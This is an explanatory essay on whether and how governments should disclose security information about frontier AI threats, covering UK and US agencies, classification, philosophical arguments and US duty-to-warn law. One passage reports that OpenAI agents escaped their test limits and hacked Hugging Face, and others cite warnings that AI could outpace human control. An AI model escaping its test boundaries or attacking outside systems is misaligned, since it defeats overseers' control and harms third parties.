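# Government Duties to Disclose Security-Relevant Information about Emerging AI Threats

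## What disclosure by a security service means

Security and intelligence agencies collect information about threats to a country and keep most of it secret. A growing part of it is about what frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can do, who is misusing them, and what has gone wrong at the companies that build them. A government makes a disclosure when it gives previously unreleased information to the public or a part of it. A public warning is a disclosure meant to make people take precautions against a stated danger. Governments have argued for decades about how much information and warning they owe people at risk from terrorism, epidemics or faulty software, and they now face the same question about AI with less experience to guide them.

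On the afternoon of 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He also had his government's AI testers publish their letter briefing him on the risks, and said that AI tools seemed to have enabled a recent cyber attack on the welfare ministry (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcements covered a forecast, an expert assessment and an incident still under investigation, and the reasons for releasing or withholding information differ for each.

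### Who knows, and how they find out

Foreign intelligence services such as the CIA and Britain's MI6 recruit human sources, while the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, intercept communications. Cyber agencies defend networks and advise the people who run them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, so the officials who warn businesses about attackers work for the same organisation as those who spy on the attackers. The closest US equivalent, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Ministries receive briefings from all of these bodies and also have direct knowledge of attacks on their own systems.

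The newest holders of such information are institutes that test AI models. The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI's website places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though this may be out of date after changes to the ministries in 2026. *Our Research Agenda*, published by AISI, calls it the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research and lists the NCSC and "the national security community" among its partners. AISI is a research body and runs no spies, but it works under some of the same restraints as a security service. The agenda says that AISI cannot publish the full scope of its methods, and it omits the details of AISI's work on dual-use science (research that can serve medicine or weapons), one of its six risk areas. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading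 a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is the industry's main point of contact in the US government for voluntary testing, and it also evaluates foreign models.

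These bodies learn about AI threats by collecting intelligence themselves, testing models, and receiving reports from companies. Collection covers intercepted messages, human sources and the technical traces that attackers leave. It is the only one of the three that can reveal what a hostile group intends. Agencies also guard it most closely, because a careless release can expose their sources and methods, meaning the people, partners and techniques they use to obtain intelligence.

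Testing produces a different kind of knowledge. It shows how a model behaves under test conditions, but not whether anyone is planning to use it that way. For cyber attacks, AISI's staff work out with the NCSC and others how a serious attack might unfold, identify the abilities a model would need to help with it, and build tests for those abilities. When they wrote the agenda, they had more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which required roughly the skill of a cyber security expert. Automated tests are quick but often fail to show the most a model can do, so specialists also question the model by hand to find out how much a skilled attacker could get from it. For ordinary crime, AISI wrote requests for criminal help, reworded them many times, put them to a range of models and had another language model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledges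 that the crime tests used only text, asked one question at a time and measured whether a model complied rather than whether a criminal would succeed.

Companies know things that neither spies nor testers do. They see their own models months before release, see how customers use them, and are the first to know when a safeguard fails. How much of this a government learns depends on what companies must report and what they choose to report. Britain was still relying on voluntary commitments in September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI about an incident involving OpenAI agents. In July, the agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents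 and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### Five kinds of information

A finding about model capabilities, such as that a model can complete a given stage of a cyber attack unaided, is the easiest kind of information to disclose without revealing how it was obtained. A government can often publish the result and withhold the prompts and tools that produced it. Publication still carries an information hazard, the risk that true information does harm by spreading. For example, an attacker could learn which model to try.

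Incidents usually have witnesses outside government, so they tend not to stay secret, but a ministry does control the order in which the facts come out. The Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to online services on 27 November 2026 and confirmed afterwards that a cyber attack had caused it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) pointed out that the government had still not named the attackers, the AI tools or the methods, and that its view that AI played a part was not a completed forensic finding.

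A hostile actor's plans are the hardest to release because the details that would make a warning useful (who, when, against which target) often point to the source. Agencies therefore tend to give only general warnings. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA announced in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they could. The announcement described their intentions but omitted almost everything that would identify a source.

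Software flaws differ from all of these because somebody can repair them. Until then, knowledge of a flaw helps both attackers and defenders, and an intelligence agency may want to keep it secret for its own use. Governments that regularly face this choice have set up an equities process to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret. A weakness in an encryption method is similar, but the fault lies in mathematics that thousands of products may share, and replacement takes years. The NCSC's timetable for moving Britain to encryption that can withstand quantum computers runs to 2031 for the highest-priority services and 2035 for the rest, according to CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate*.

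An agency can usually publish a forecast without endangering a source if it leaves out the evidence behind it. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) projects AI-enabled threats to 2028, and in another publication that autumn the agency judged it highly likely that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by that year. The risk is that the forecast later proves wrong. Researchers who study warnings measure how often this happens with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no harmful event follows.

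### Who hears it

In the weeks before 2 December 2026, US AI companies told the government about discoveries that weakened some encryption methods in use. In computer security terms, the companies had "disclosed" the discoveries, although the public did not yet know about them. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint public statement acknowledging the discoveries and saying that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned.

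The NSA issued separate guidance the same day for people who run or supply classified and military networks. The agency told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods and, as Matishak and Martin noted, suggested longer keys for one established method as a stopgap. Operators were to isolate and monitor systems they could not fix at once. The tone was also graver. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". British officials' message to the public the next day was much shorter. Banks, phone makers and browser companies would make the changes, and the best thing people could do was keep their devices up to date.

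All of these texts were public, so the audiences differed more in what officials asked them to do than in what they could read. No audience learned which methods were affected. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptography researcher who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Reporters could not establish whether the warning referred to research that the AI company Anthropic had published days before. Network operators had instructions to follow, but anyone who wanted to judge how serious the discoveries were had to rely on the agencies' own assessment.

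When an agency can identify the people at risk, it can warn them privately and in more detail. A private notice can include details that would help other attackers if published. The NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in its latest reporting year, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). But private notices can't reach people whom the agency cannot identify in advance, and many AI risks affect such people. To warn them, the NCSC has to address everyone. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in frontier AI changes their calculation of risk.

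Disclosure can also go to the companies that build AI, because they can remove the danger at its source. AISI tells them about the worrying capabilities and weak safeguards it finds, sometimes before a model is released. If a developer fixes a problem quietly, the public may be as well protected as if it had been told, but without learning that the problem existed.

A security service can disclose information to legislators without making it public. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee and the intelligence committees of the US Congress may see secret material and question the agencies about it, but their members may not repeat what they learn. Onwurah's committee does not have standing access to secret material. It works mainly in public, and she told the minister that she intended to publish her letter and his reply.

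Allied governments often share information that their voters do not have. This may protect people, but it is not disclosure, because no part of the public learns anything. The Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement to share intercepted communications. Under originator control, whoever supplied a piece of intelligence decides whether it may be passed on, so a British minister who wants to publish a warning may need Washington's consent. AISI also lists the US government among the main recipients of its findings.

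### Legal, political and moral duties

A legal duty rests on a statute, a constitution, a treaty or a judgment, and a court or regulator can enforce it. Many of the legal duties that now affect AI and cyber security are owed to the state. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance, would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Such a rule gives the government more information but does not establish what the government must tell anyone else. As it stood on 30 November, the bill also left open whether it would cover government services, and the Prime Minister's Office promised to review that question.

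Governments also make commitments that no court enforces. Burnham proposed four international "guardrails" for AI, one of which is that governments and the public should be told about its risks, but a citizen who is told nothing cannot sue to enforce a proposal. The phrase "duty to warn" generally means an obligation to alert people in danger. In US intelligence policy it refers to Intelligence Community Directive 191, an internal rule about threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap. The head of the intelligence community issued the directive, and Congress did not enact it. Such rules can still change conduct, because officials who ignore them answer to their superiors and sometimes to legislators.

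A moral duty is something officials owe people whether or not any rule requires it, and it can conflict with a law that requires secrecy. In public arguments about AI, people often switch between legal duties, promises and moral duties without saying so. "The government should have told us" may mean that officials broke the law, that they broke a promise, or that they did neither and still acted wrongly.

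### How information becomes secret, and stops being secret

Classification is the formal marking of information as secret because its release would harm national security. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set out the system. An authorised official must find that the information falls into one of several listed categories, such as intelligence sources and methods, scientific matters related to national security, or vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and must be able to describe the damage that unauthorised release could cause. Information is marked Confidential if its release could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Anyone who reuses the information in a new document carries the marking over, and most classified documents are created this way. Britain's markings are Official, Secret and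 Top Secret, and Official covers most of the daily business of government.

The US order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. It also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. An alarming test result inside an AI company is therefore confidential business information, not a state secret. If the company shares the result with an institute, their agreement may restrict publication even if the result is not classified. A government that can declassify its own secrets may therefore still need the company's consent to publish the result.

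Declassification removes a record's classified status. The classifying official sets a date or event at which secrecy should end, and most US records of historical value lose their protection automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies. Members of the public can ask for an earlier review. These processes are too slow for a technology that changes within months. For warnings, the important provision is that senior officials may, in exceptional cases, release information because the public interest in it outweighs the damage from disclosure. An agency can also write a new, unclassified text that gives its conclusion and omits the secret evidence.

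### What the evidence can settle

Statutes and judgments establish what a government must and may not do, but not whether those rules are good. Likewise, a court that refuses damages to someone whom officials failed to warn has not found that the officials behaved well. Both questions call for moral argument, but its conclusions depend on premises about risk and trust that often need factual evidence.

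Histories of earlier warnings, about diseases or terrorist plots, show what officials knew, when they spoke and what followed, but not what would have followed had they kept quiet. If an agency warns of an attack and no attack comes, the warning may have deterred it, or there may never have been a plot. Statistics on many warnings help with this, though they leave out whatever nobody counted. The NCSC's 1,831 reports, for example, cover only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to report.

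Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can warn one group and not another. Most concern familiar dangers such as storms, where people have some idea of what to do. The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which AISI wrote that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Someone who reads that warning has no obvious way to protect themselves, as they might in a storm by going down to the cellar.

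The record of AI disclosures is recent and directly relevant, but the agencies chose what went into it. An outsider can compare what they published with what later came out through leaks, companies or inquiries. If an agency has published nothing on a matter and nothing has come out elsewhere, an outsider cannot tell whether the agency knew nothing or kept what it knew secret.

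## Moral arguments for and against a duty to tell the public

Suppose a government institute tests an AI model that anyone can pay to use. With no human help, the model breaks into a copy of a typical hospital network and locks the patient records. Neither the developer nor any hospital knows the model can do this. The institute ran the test itself, so it has no spy or foreign partner to protect. Most people would agree that the institute should do something, but they might disagree about whom it must tell, how much it must reveal, and when.

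### Protection, self-government and accountability

The protection argument starts from the rescue premise that anyone who can, with little sacrifice, prevent grave harm to others by warning them must do so. Its second premise is the factual claim that an agency which discovers a danger before anyone else is often in that position. Together, these imply that the agency must often warn. Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) made famous a more demanding version of the rescue premise, that we must prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance.

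Few people would reject the milder version. A walker who finds that a bridge has collapsed should stop the next car. The institute has further reasons to speak, because taxpayers fund it to find such dangers and keeping the result secret may prevent anyone else from giving the warning.

The factual premise is less secure. Hospitals could perhaps cut their records systems off from the internet in a day, but patients could do almost nothing, and some might put off treatment out of fear. If the developer can block the behaviour overnight, telling the developer may save more people than telling the newspapers. If the developer has released the model for download, nobody can recall it, and the hospitals will have to defend themselves. The argument therefore establishes a duty to protect people, which an agency can often meet by telling the few who can act. It requires a public warning only when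 the public can do something useful, or when the agency cannot find the people at risk.

The self-government argument covers even people who can do nothing to protect themselves, because they can still vote. Its premises are that citizens of a democracy have a right to judge the policies they live under, and that they cannot do so without the main facts. A government that has those facts therefore owes them to its citizens. Jeremy Bentham made an early version of the argument around 1789 in *The Principles of International Law*, where he attacked the secrecy of British diplomacy. "Over measures of which you have no knowledge, you can apply no controul," he wrote. He argued that a minister who led the nation into war without its knowledge was taxing it and maintaining troops against its will, which everyone agreed ministers could not do. Parliament could refuse money for the war or punish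 the minister afterwards, but Bentham thought both remedies nearly worthless, because the enemy might be about to invade by then and a majority rarely punishes its own ministers. A 2026 post on the American Philosophical Association's *Blog of the APA* puts the underlying idea in modern terms, arguing that secrecy compromises citizens' standing as co-authors of the policies that bind them.

Suppose Parliament is about to vote on whether developers must have their models tested before sale, and ministers oppose the bill as unnecessary. Members who do not know about the hospital test lack the most important fact against the ministers' case. They need the finding before the vote, but not the prompts that produced it. One reply is that a committee could hear the evidence in private on everyone's behalf, but voters would then have no way to tell whether the committee had judged well.

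Bentham conceded that an informed public might judge badly too. He wrote that for a hundred years British ministers had generally been less eager for war than the people, and that the newspapers always took the nation's side. So informing citizens and letting them decide may not lead to better AI policy. The self-government argument is that the decision belongs to them even if they may get it wrong.

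The argument from accountability is that an agency's officials make mistakes and have interests of their own, secrecy lets them conceal both, and outsiders can correct only what they find out about. Officials should therefore have to disclose what they know unless they can justify withholding it. Bentham thought that secrecy gave ministers every temptation to misbehave and removed every check. He also called it a perk of office because it let ignorant men pretend to be wise. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* describes the remedy Bentham proposed in his later constitutional writing, a "Public Opinion Tribunal" made up of anyone in the world who took an interest in what officials did. The tribunal was a useful fiction, and its only power was publicity. According to *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), a study of his political theory, Bentham thought that distrust of rulers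 went together with trust in them.

In the hospital case, accountability requires the institute to reveal when it ran the test, whom it told and why it waited. The institute can disclose most of this after the hospitals have made repairs, provided someone else sets the date. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that officials who expect requests for their documents may stop writing things down. Bentham's partial answer, for the courts, was that even when a judge heard evidence in private, someone must keep a record so that others could later discover an injustice.

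These arguments put the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy. In a footnote, Bentham challenged his opponents to describe a case in which openness would do some specific mischief. He thought they would struggle, partly because Britain was too strong to need surprise, but a hospital has no such advantage over attackers who can buy the same AI model as everyone else. Elsewhere he accepted that such cases exist. In *On Publicity*, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" but would still suspend publicity where it would help an enemy. Tyler finds similar exceptions in Bentham's writing on trials, for state secrets and for evidence that would endanger an informant, and notes that Bentham wanted independent scrutiny of claims about national security. Sissela Bok similarly argued in *Secrets* (1982) that secrecy is not wrong in itself, but that people who hold power over others and claim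 a right to secrecy have to justify it.

### Agreeing to secrecy in advance

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the rule on which the person acts) is incompatible with publicity. A rule for withholding information fails this test if officials can succeed only by hiding the rule, or if announcing it would turn everyone against them. A government AI institute could announce that it withholds findings until hospitals have secured their networks, but announcing that it withholds findings that embarrass ministers would probably turn the public against it.

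Whether a policy passes Kant's publicity test depends largely on how officials word the rule behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police operation against a local mafia. The operation is not unjust, but it would fail if police announced the date. They can, however, safely announce a general policy of surprise raids. But if officials word a rule generally enough, almost anything passes, including "withhold whatever the public is better off not knowing". The philosopher David Luban suggested asking why publication would defeat the plan. A plan is probably unjust if it would fail because citizens would resist on good moral grounds, but it doesn't count against a plan that criminals would exploit the news. Kant did not treat passing the test as proof of justice, since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans.

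The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick rejected this approach. He thought that secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong act right, and that this opinion should stay fairly secret too. In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) accepted that governments need secrets but held that the rules about those secrets must be public. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* quotes his condition as "second order publicity about first order secrecy". For example, drivers know that the police use unmarked cars and can campaign against the practice without knowing which cars they are.

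On this view, people can consent to a rule without knowing every case in which officials will apply it. They may want a rule that permits some secrets, because certain policies they support would fail if they were made public. If they have debated and accepted such a rule, officials who keep a secret under it act with the public's authority and wrong nobody. The institute would have to make its rule public, but could keep the hospital result secret for a while. The rule might require the institute to tell affected hospitals within a week and publish the finding within six months, bar it from ever publishing the method of attack, and let a judge hear objections.

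Public consent to secrecy is the best argument against a general duty to disclose, but it justifies fewer secrets than agencies might like. Telling people that secrets exist is not the same as getting their consent. AISI says that it holds back some of its methods, but the public never had the chance to debate and reject that policy. Consent also covers only what people could foresee. Voters who accepted that spies' names must stay secret did not agree to secrecy about what a commercial product can do.

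Thompson also offered necessity as a ground for secrecy, and *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* criticises both grounds. The Blog of the APA raises a related doubt about emergencies. A government needs a principle that allows it to set aside the usual limits on its power, and saying that secrecy is necessary may not provide one.

Another defence of secrecy starts from the idea that political authority is "content-independent", which is the focus of *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*. On this view, citizens have reason to obey a decision because of who made it and how, whatever its content, so a decision may be legitimate even if citizens do not know what it contains. But they would still be unable to take it into account at the next election, so the accountability argument would stand.

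Even a well-debated rule needs somebody to apply it. *When states keep secrets, who decides which ones are worth keeping?* (Forrester, 2013) describes the conventional view that the executive should decide and that lawmakers and judges should supervise it. In *Secrets and Leaks*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) points out that these supervisors lack the information to tell how much harm disclosure would do. Suppose a committee asks why the hospital result is still secret after a year, and the institute replies that publication would show criminals which model to use. The only experts who can advise the committee on whether that is true work for the institute.

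The problem is partly by design. The legal scholar Eric Posner, in a *New Republic* review of Sagar's book, noted that the American founders gave foreign affairs to the executive because they expected Congress to leak. The journalist Jack Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, described the result as a system of secrecy that keeps growing with little resistance from the courts or Congress.

AI test results are easier for a committee to check than ordinary intelligence, because the committee cannot easily interview an agency's informant but can hire independent specialists to run similar tests on the same model. If the model is unreleased, the committee would need the developer's cooperation. It would also have to trust the specialists with any dangerous method they found, but that is a smaller problem than having no second opinion.

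### Harm, error and exaggeration

Disclosure can itself hurt people. If an agency owes people a warning for the sake of their safety, that duty gives it no reason to make true statements that would leave them less safe. This argument defeats any duty to publish everything, but it gives weaker support for publishing nothing, because usually only part of a finding is an information hazard.

Another objection is that intelligence is uncertain. People rely on official statements, so a warning based on weak evidence may give them a false belief that leads to serious harm. For example, a hospital that disconnects its network in response may have to cancel operations. On this view, the agency should wait until it is more certain. But an agency can disclose a finding together with its uncertainty. If a model succeeds in two out of fifty attempts on an institute's test network, the institute can report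 that figure and explain how the test network differs from a real one. Some readers will still misunderstand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the fear of misinterpretation among the paternalistic grounds on which governments refuse to release technical documents. An official who withholds a finding for that reason is deciding for other people how much risk they should take.

Agencies may also exaggerate threats, because frightened voters are more willing to give them money and powers, and outsiders cannot check claims that rest on secret evidence. Critics conclude that a duty to warn would give agencies an excuse to frighten people. They have reason to worry. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 found that the government's dossier on Iraqi weapons may have left readers with the impression that the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. But that government had chosen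 what to release, and an agency with that discretion has more room to exaggerate than one that must also publish reassuring results. The risk of exaggeration is therefore a reason to make agencies release evidence with their warnings rather than leave disclosure to their discretion.

### Changing the facts of the case

In the easiest version of the hospital case, criminals are likely to try the attack within months, hospitals can block it in a day, and a warning would teach attackers little. The institute must tell the hospitals and the developer at once. It should publish the finding soon afterwards, because lawmakers need it and the institute no longer has a good reason to withhold it.

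Suppose instead that an attack is very unlikely, perhaps because the model needs more computing power than most criminals can afford. The institute should still tell the hospitals if a day's work would protect them, since an easy precaution can be worth taking against an unlikely danger. If the only precaution were to cancel operations, the institute could reasonably wait for better evidence. The self-government argument is hardly weaker in this case, because lawmakers regularly decide what to do about unlikely disasters, such as floods and reactor accidents, and they need to know about a danger to do so.

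Suppose an attack is likely but nobody can do much about it soon, because the vulnerable equipment will take five years to replace. A public warning would frighten many patients without protecting any of them this year, so someone who cared only about protection might keep quiet. But replacing the equipment would take public money, and voters cannot demand or refuse that spending if they do not know about the problem. When individuals cannot protect themselves, the case for telling them rests mainly on their role as citizens, which favours a sober report to Parliament over an emergency announcement.

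The warning might also teach attackers a lot. If typing one sentence into the model is enough to start the attack, the institute should not publish that sentence, and it may have to withhold the model's name while the developer works on a fix. It can usually still say that it has found a serious weakness and told the developer. Silence is easiest to defend if nobody can fix the weakness and even announcing that it exists would lead attackers to look for it. The institute would then need a rule for such cases that the public had already debated, an independent person with immediate access to the file, and a date to review the decision.

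### Disclosure without permission

None of this excuses an institute that keeps quiet to spare a minister embarrassment. Suppose criminals are likely to attack and hospitals could protect themselves in a day, but the institute says nothing because the minister has just praised the developer. An official who knows this complains to her superiors, who tell her to drop it. She then has to decide whether to tell the hospitals herself.

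It counts in her favour that the institute has failed in its duty and that the people who could give her permission are the ones at fault. Sagar's account of oversight strengthens her case, because judges and lawmakers who depend on the executive for information may learn of the failure only from someone like her. The Australian magazine Inside Story reports that he regards leaks as the only credible and effective way to hold national security officials to account. Leakers know the material, and relying on them avoids the problem of a regulator coming to identify with the people it regulates.

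Sagar nevertheless worries, according to Inside Story, that leakers may act from personal or partisan motives and that leaking government secrets undermines the rule of law. He would keep unauthorised disclosure of classified material illegal because, as *When are leaks legitimate?* summarises his view, no single official can know which disclosures will serve the public in the end. The official in the hospital case may not know that the developer will block the attack tomorrow, or that the police are watching a gang that plans to use it.

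The same disagreement followed Edward Snowden's release of secret NSA files in 2013. The Claremont Review of Books wrote that Americans had learned about domestic surveillance that vitally concerned them, but that responsible officials had warned of damage to the fight against terrorism and nuclear proliferation. In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book in the CIA's journal, Jason Manosevitz traced both abuse and leaks to the clandestine nature of intelligence work, and thought they damaged the security that secrecy was meant to provide.

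Sagar argues that an official may sometimes be right to break the law by disclosing information, but only if the disclosure reveals real wrongdoing, rests on good evidence, poses a proportionate risk to public safety and is no wider than necessary. Bok reached similar conditions by analysing how whistleblowers dissent, break a loyalty and accuse someone. She argues that they should therefore check the facts, try internal routes first, be fair to the accused and normally act under their own names.

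Kant used his test to reject a right of rebellion, because a people that openly claimed one when founding a state would leave its ruler without real authority. Similarly, if a government announced that any official may publish whatever she thinks the public should know, allies would stop sharing secrets with it. A narrower rule can pass the test. It would let an official reveal proof that her superiors are hiding a deadly danger for their own benefit, but only after internal complaints have failed and only to people who can act on it.

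Under that rule, the official may tell the hospitals what the model can do, but she may not post the method online. Her position would be much weaker if the institute had kept quiet because it honestly believed that a warning would help attackers. Even if that belief were mistaken, an error of judgement is not the kind of wrongdoing Sagar has in mind. In that case, she should take her objection to an overseer with the authority to see the file. Even in the stronger case, showing that she acted rightly would not settle whether a court should acquit her. Sagar would keep the law she broke, partly because other officials will be just as confident with less reason.

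## What United States law requires

No federal statute gives Americans a general right to be told about dangers their government has discovered. Congress and the agencies have written narrower rules, often after a particular failure, and most leave the final decision on disclosure to an official.

### The intelligence agencies' duty to warn

The nearest thing to a general duty binds only the intelligence community, a group of eighteen agencies that includes the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, on 21 July 2015. Under the directive, an agency that has "credible and specific" information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. The victim may be American or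 foreign, and the target may be a group, a business or a building.

One senior officer checks that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty to warn. If the warning goes ahead, the agency writes an unclassified version where it can, leaving out anything that would identify a source. An officer may deliver the warning in person or, if nothing else would protect the source, anonymously. When one agency finds a threat in another's intelligence, the agency that supplied the intelligence decides whether to warn. If there is no time to consult, an officer can warn first and tell the others within five days.

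Intelligence officers gave such warnings long before 2015. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) describes a 1995 case in northern Iraq in which a CIA team, claiming to be from the State Department, had to tell an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards meant to kill him.

An agency may waive the duty if the victim already knows of the threat, if there is no reasonable way to reach him, or if he is in danger only because he is taking part in an armed conflict. It may also waive the duty if it reasonably believes the victim is a terrorist, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal. The broadest ground is that a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. The directive gives these grounds as examples, so an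 agency may rely on others. If none applies and officials are unsure whether a threat meets the threshold, they should warn the victim.

The duty to warn would plainly cover some AI threats. If the NSA learned that a gang planned to use an AI model to shut down the ventilators at a named hospital next week, it would have to warn the hospital unless it could justify a waiver. A blog post, emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), raised the question of digital attacks a month after Clapper signed the directive. The directive's wording mostly answers it, because the duty depends on the harm threatened, whatever the means. The directive doesn't cover an attack that steals patient records or empties a bank, however costly, unless somebody also faces death, serious injury or kidnapping.

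The test result from the previous section, in which a model broke into a copy of a typical hospital network, would not meet the directive's threshold, because nobody is known to be planning an attack and the potential victims are all the hospitals with similar networks. A forecast that AI may escape human control falls even further short. The directive also does not apply to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is not an intelligence agency.

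The directive is harder to apply when an AI system endangers people and no human intends it. It defines intentional killing as "the deliberate killing of a specific individual or group of individuals", which does not require the killer to be human. An AI agent that had picked a victim and begun to plan might therefore fit the definition, although the drafters presumably had human plotters in mind. An agent that cut off a hospital's power while pursuing some other goal would fit it badly. The definition of serious bodily injury does not mention deliberateness, but the threat must still be "directed at" someone. An agency's lawyers could conclude that it had no duty to warn in such a case, but they could also cite the instruction to resolve doubts in favour of warning.

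Nobody outside government can force an agency to warn, because Directive 191 states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. In 2015 the Federation of American Scientists found no statute or precedent that would compel the agencies to warn, and concluded that they seemed to have assumed the duty voluntarily. Congress gave the duty a limited basis in statute in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), after legislators became worried about Iranian plots against former American officials. The U.S. Code's *Requirements with respect to duty to warn former senior officials* applies once an agency has decided under Directive 191 that it must warn a US person inside the country, and has done so or arranged for someone else to. The head of the agency must then immediately tell the FBI director and any federal bodyguards the person has, and the FBI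 must keep a record. The provision does not change how agencies decide whether to warn.

### The Khashoggi records

On 2 October 2018, Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist who lived in the United States and wrote for the *Washington Post*, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Eight days later, reporters asked a State Department spokesman whether American intelligence had picked up a threat to him. The spokesman said that he could not discuss intelligence matters but that the United States had not known about the disappearance in advance.

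The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, and the Committee to Protect Journalists requested all records about the duty to warn Khashoggi. They relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, and on Directive 191, which requires agencies to document their warnings and waivers. The CIA, the NSA, the FBI and ODNI refused to confirm or deny having such records, which lawyers call a Glomar response.

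The agencies won in the trial court, which held that the government "needs secrecy to discover what others do in secret", Courthouse News reported. On appeal, Human Rights Watch (2020) argued that the refusal served no legitimate security interest and left courts and the public unable to tell whether the United States was fulfilling its duty. The appeal failed, and Judge Katsas (2021) accepted the agencies' reasoning in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency*. Admitting that records existed would show that an agency had been able to learn of the plot, which might tell the plotters how the United States had been listening. If there were none, saying so would reveal a gap in its intelligence. An agency also cannot say whether it has records only when the answer is harmless, because people would soon work out what a refusal meant.

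The journalists' committee objected that a file might contain only an anonymous tip or press cuttings, so its existence would prove little. Katsas replied that a mere suspicion could lead a target to take countermeasures. In national security cases, his court asks only whether the predicted harm is "logical or plausible", so he did not require the agencies to prove that harm would follow.

The spokesman's denial made no difference either. Under the court's precedents, an agency loses its right to keep a secret only if the agency itself, its parent department or the President has officially revealed it. A statement by one department about what "the United States" knew did not bind the CIA. So if the Commerce Secretary described an AI threat at a press conference, the NSA could still decline to say whether it had any records on the subject.

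The decision makes it almost impossible for outsiders to check compliance with Directive 191 in the cases that matter most, because officials must record why they did not warn someone but need not admit that the record exists. The court's reasoning is weaker for AI testing. CAISI is publicly known to test models, so confirming that it holds records on a well-known model would not expose an informant or an intercepted call. The CIA and ODNI accepted a similar limit in a separate New York case about records of Khashoggi's death. They conceded that they could not give a Glomar response because the request covered the CIA's acknowledged investigation after the murder.

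### Lockerbie and notice of aviation threats

On 5 December 1988, a man called the US embassy in Helsinki and said someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration alerted airlines, and the State Department passed the warning to its embassies. The embassy in Moscow posted it on a notice board so staff could decide whether to change their travel plans. Most people with a Pan Am ticket did not hear about the warning. On 21 December, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The route had begun with a connecting flight from Frankfurt.

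Investigators concluded that the call had been a hoax and its timing a coincidence. This finding did little to answer the bereaved families, who complained that officials had given government employees a choice and denied it to everyone else. A presidential commission took up the issue, and in November 1990 Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act.

The U.S. Code's *Information about threats to civil aviation* requires the President to have guidelines for telling the public about threats "in appropriate cases". The guidelines must name the officials who decide. Those officials must consider how specific and credible the threat is, whether the authorities can counter it, whether a warning would endanger intelligence sources and methods, and whether passengers could reduce their own risk. The government must cancel any flight it cannot make adequately safe. Officials may limit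 a warning to selected travellers only if the threat applies to those travellers alone.

This goes further than AI law, since it assigns the decision to identifiable people and specifies what they must consider. But it never requires a public warning about any particular threat, so an official who considers all the factors and stays silent has complied. Similarly, the nearest equivalent for attacks on the ground requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to run a system of public terrorism warnings and issue them "as appropriate".

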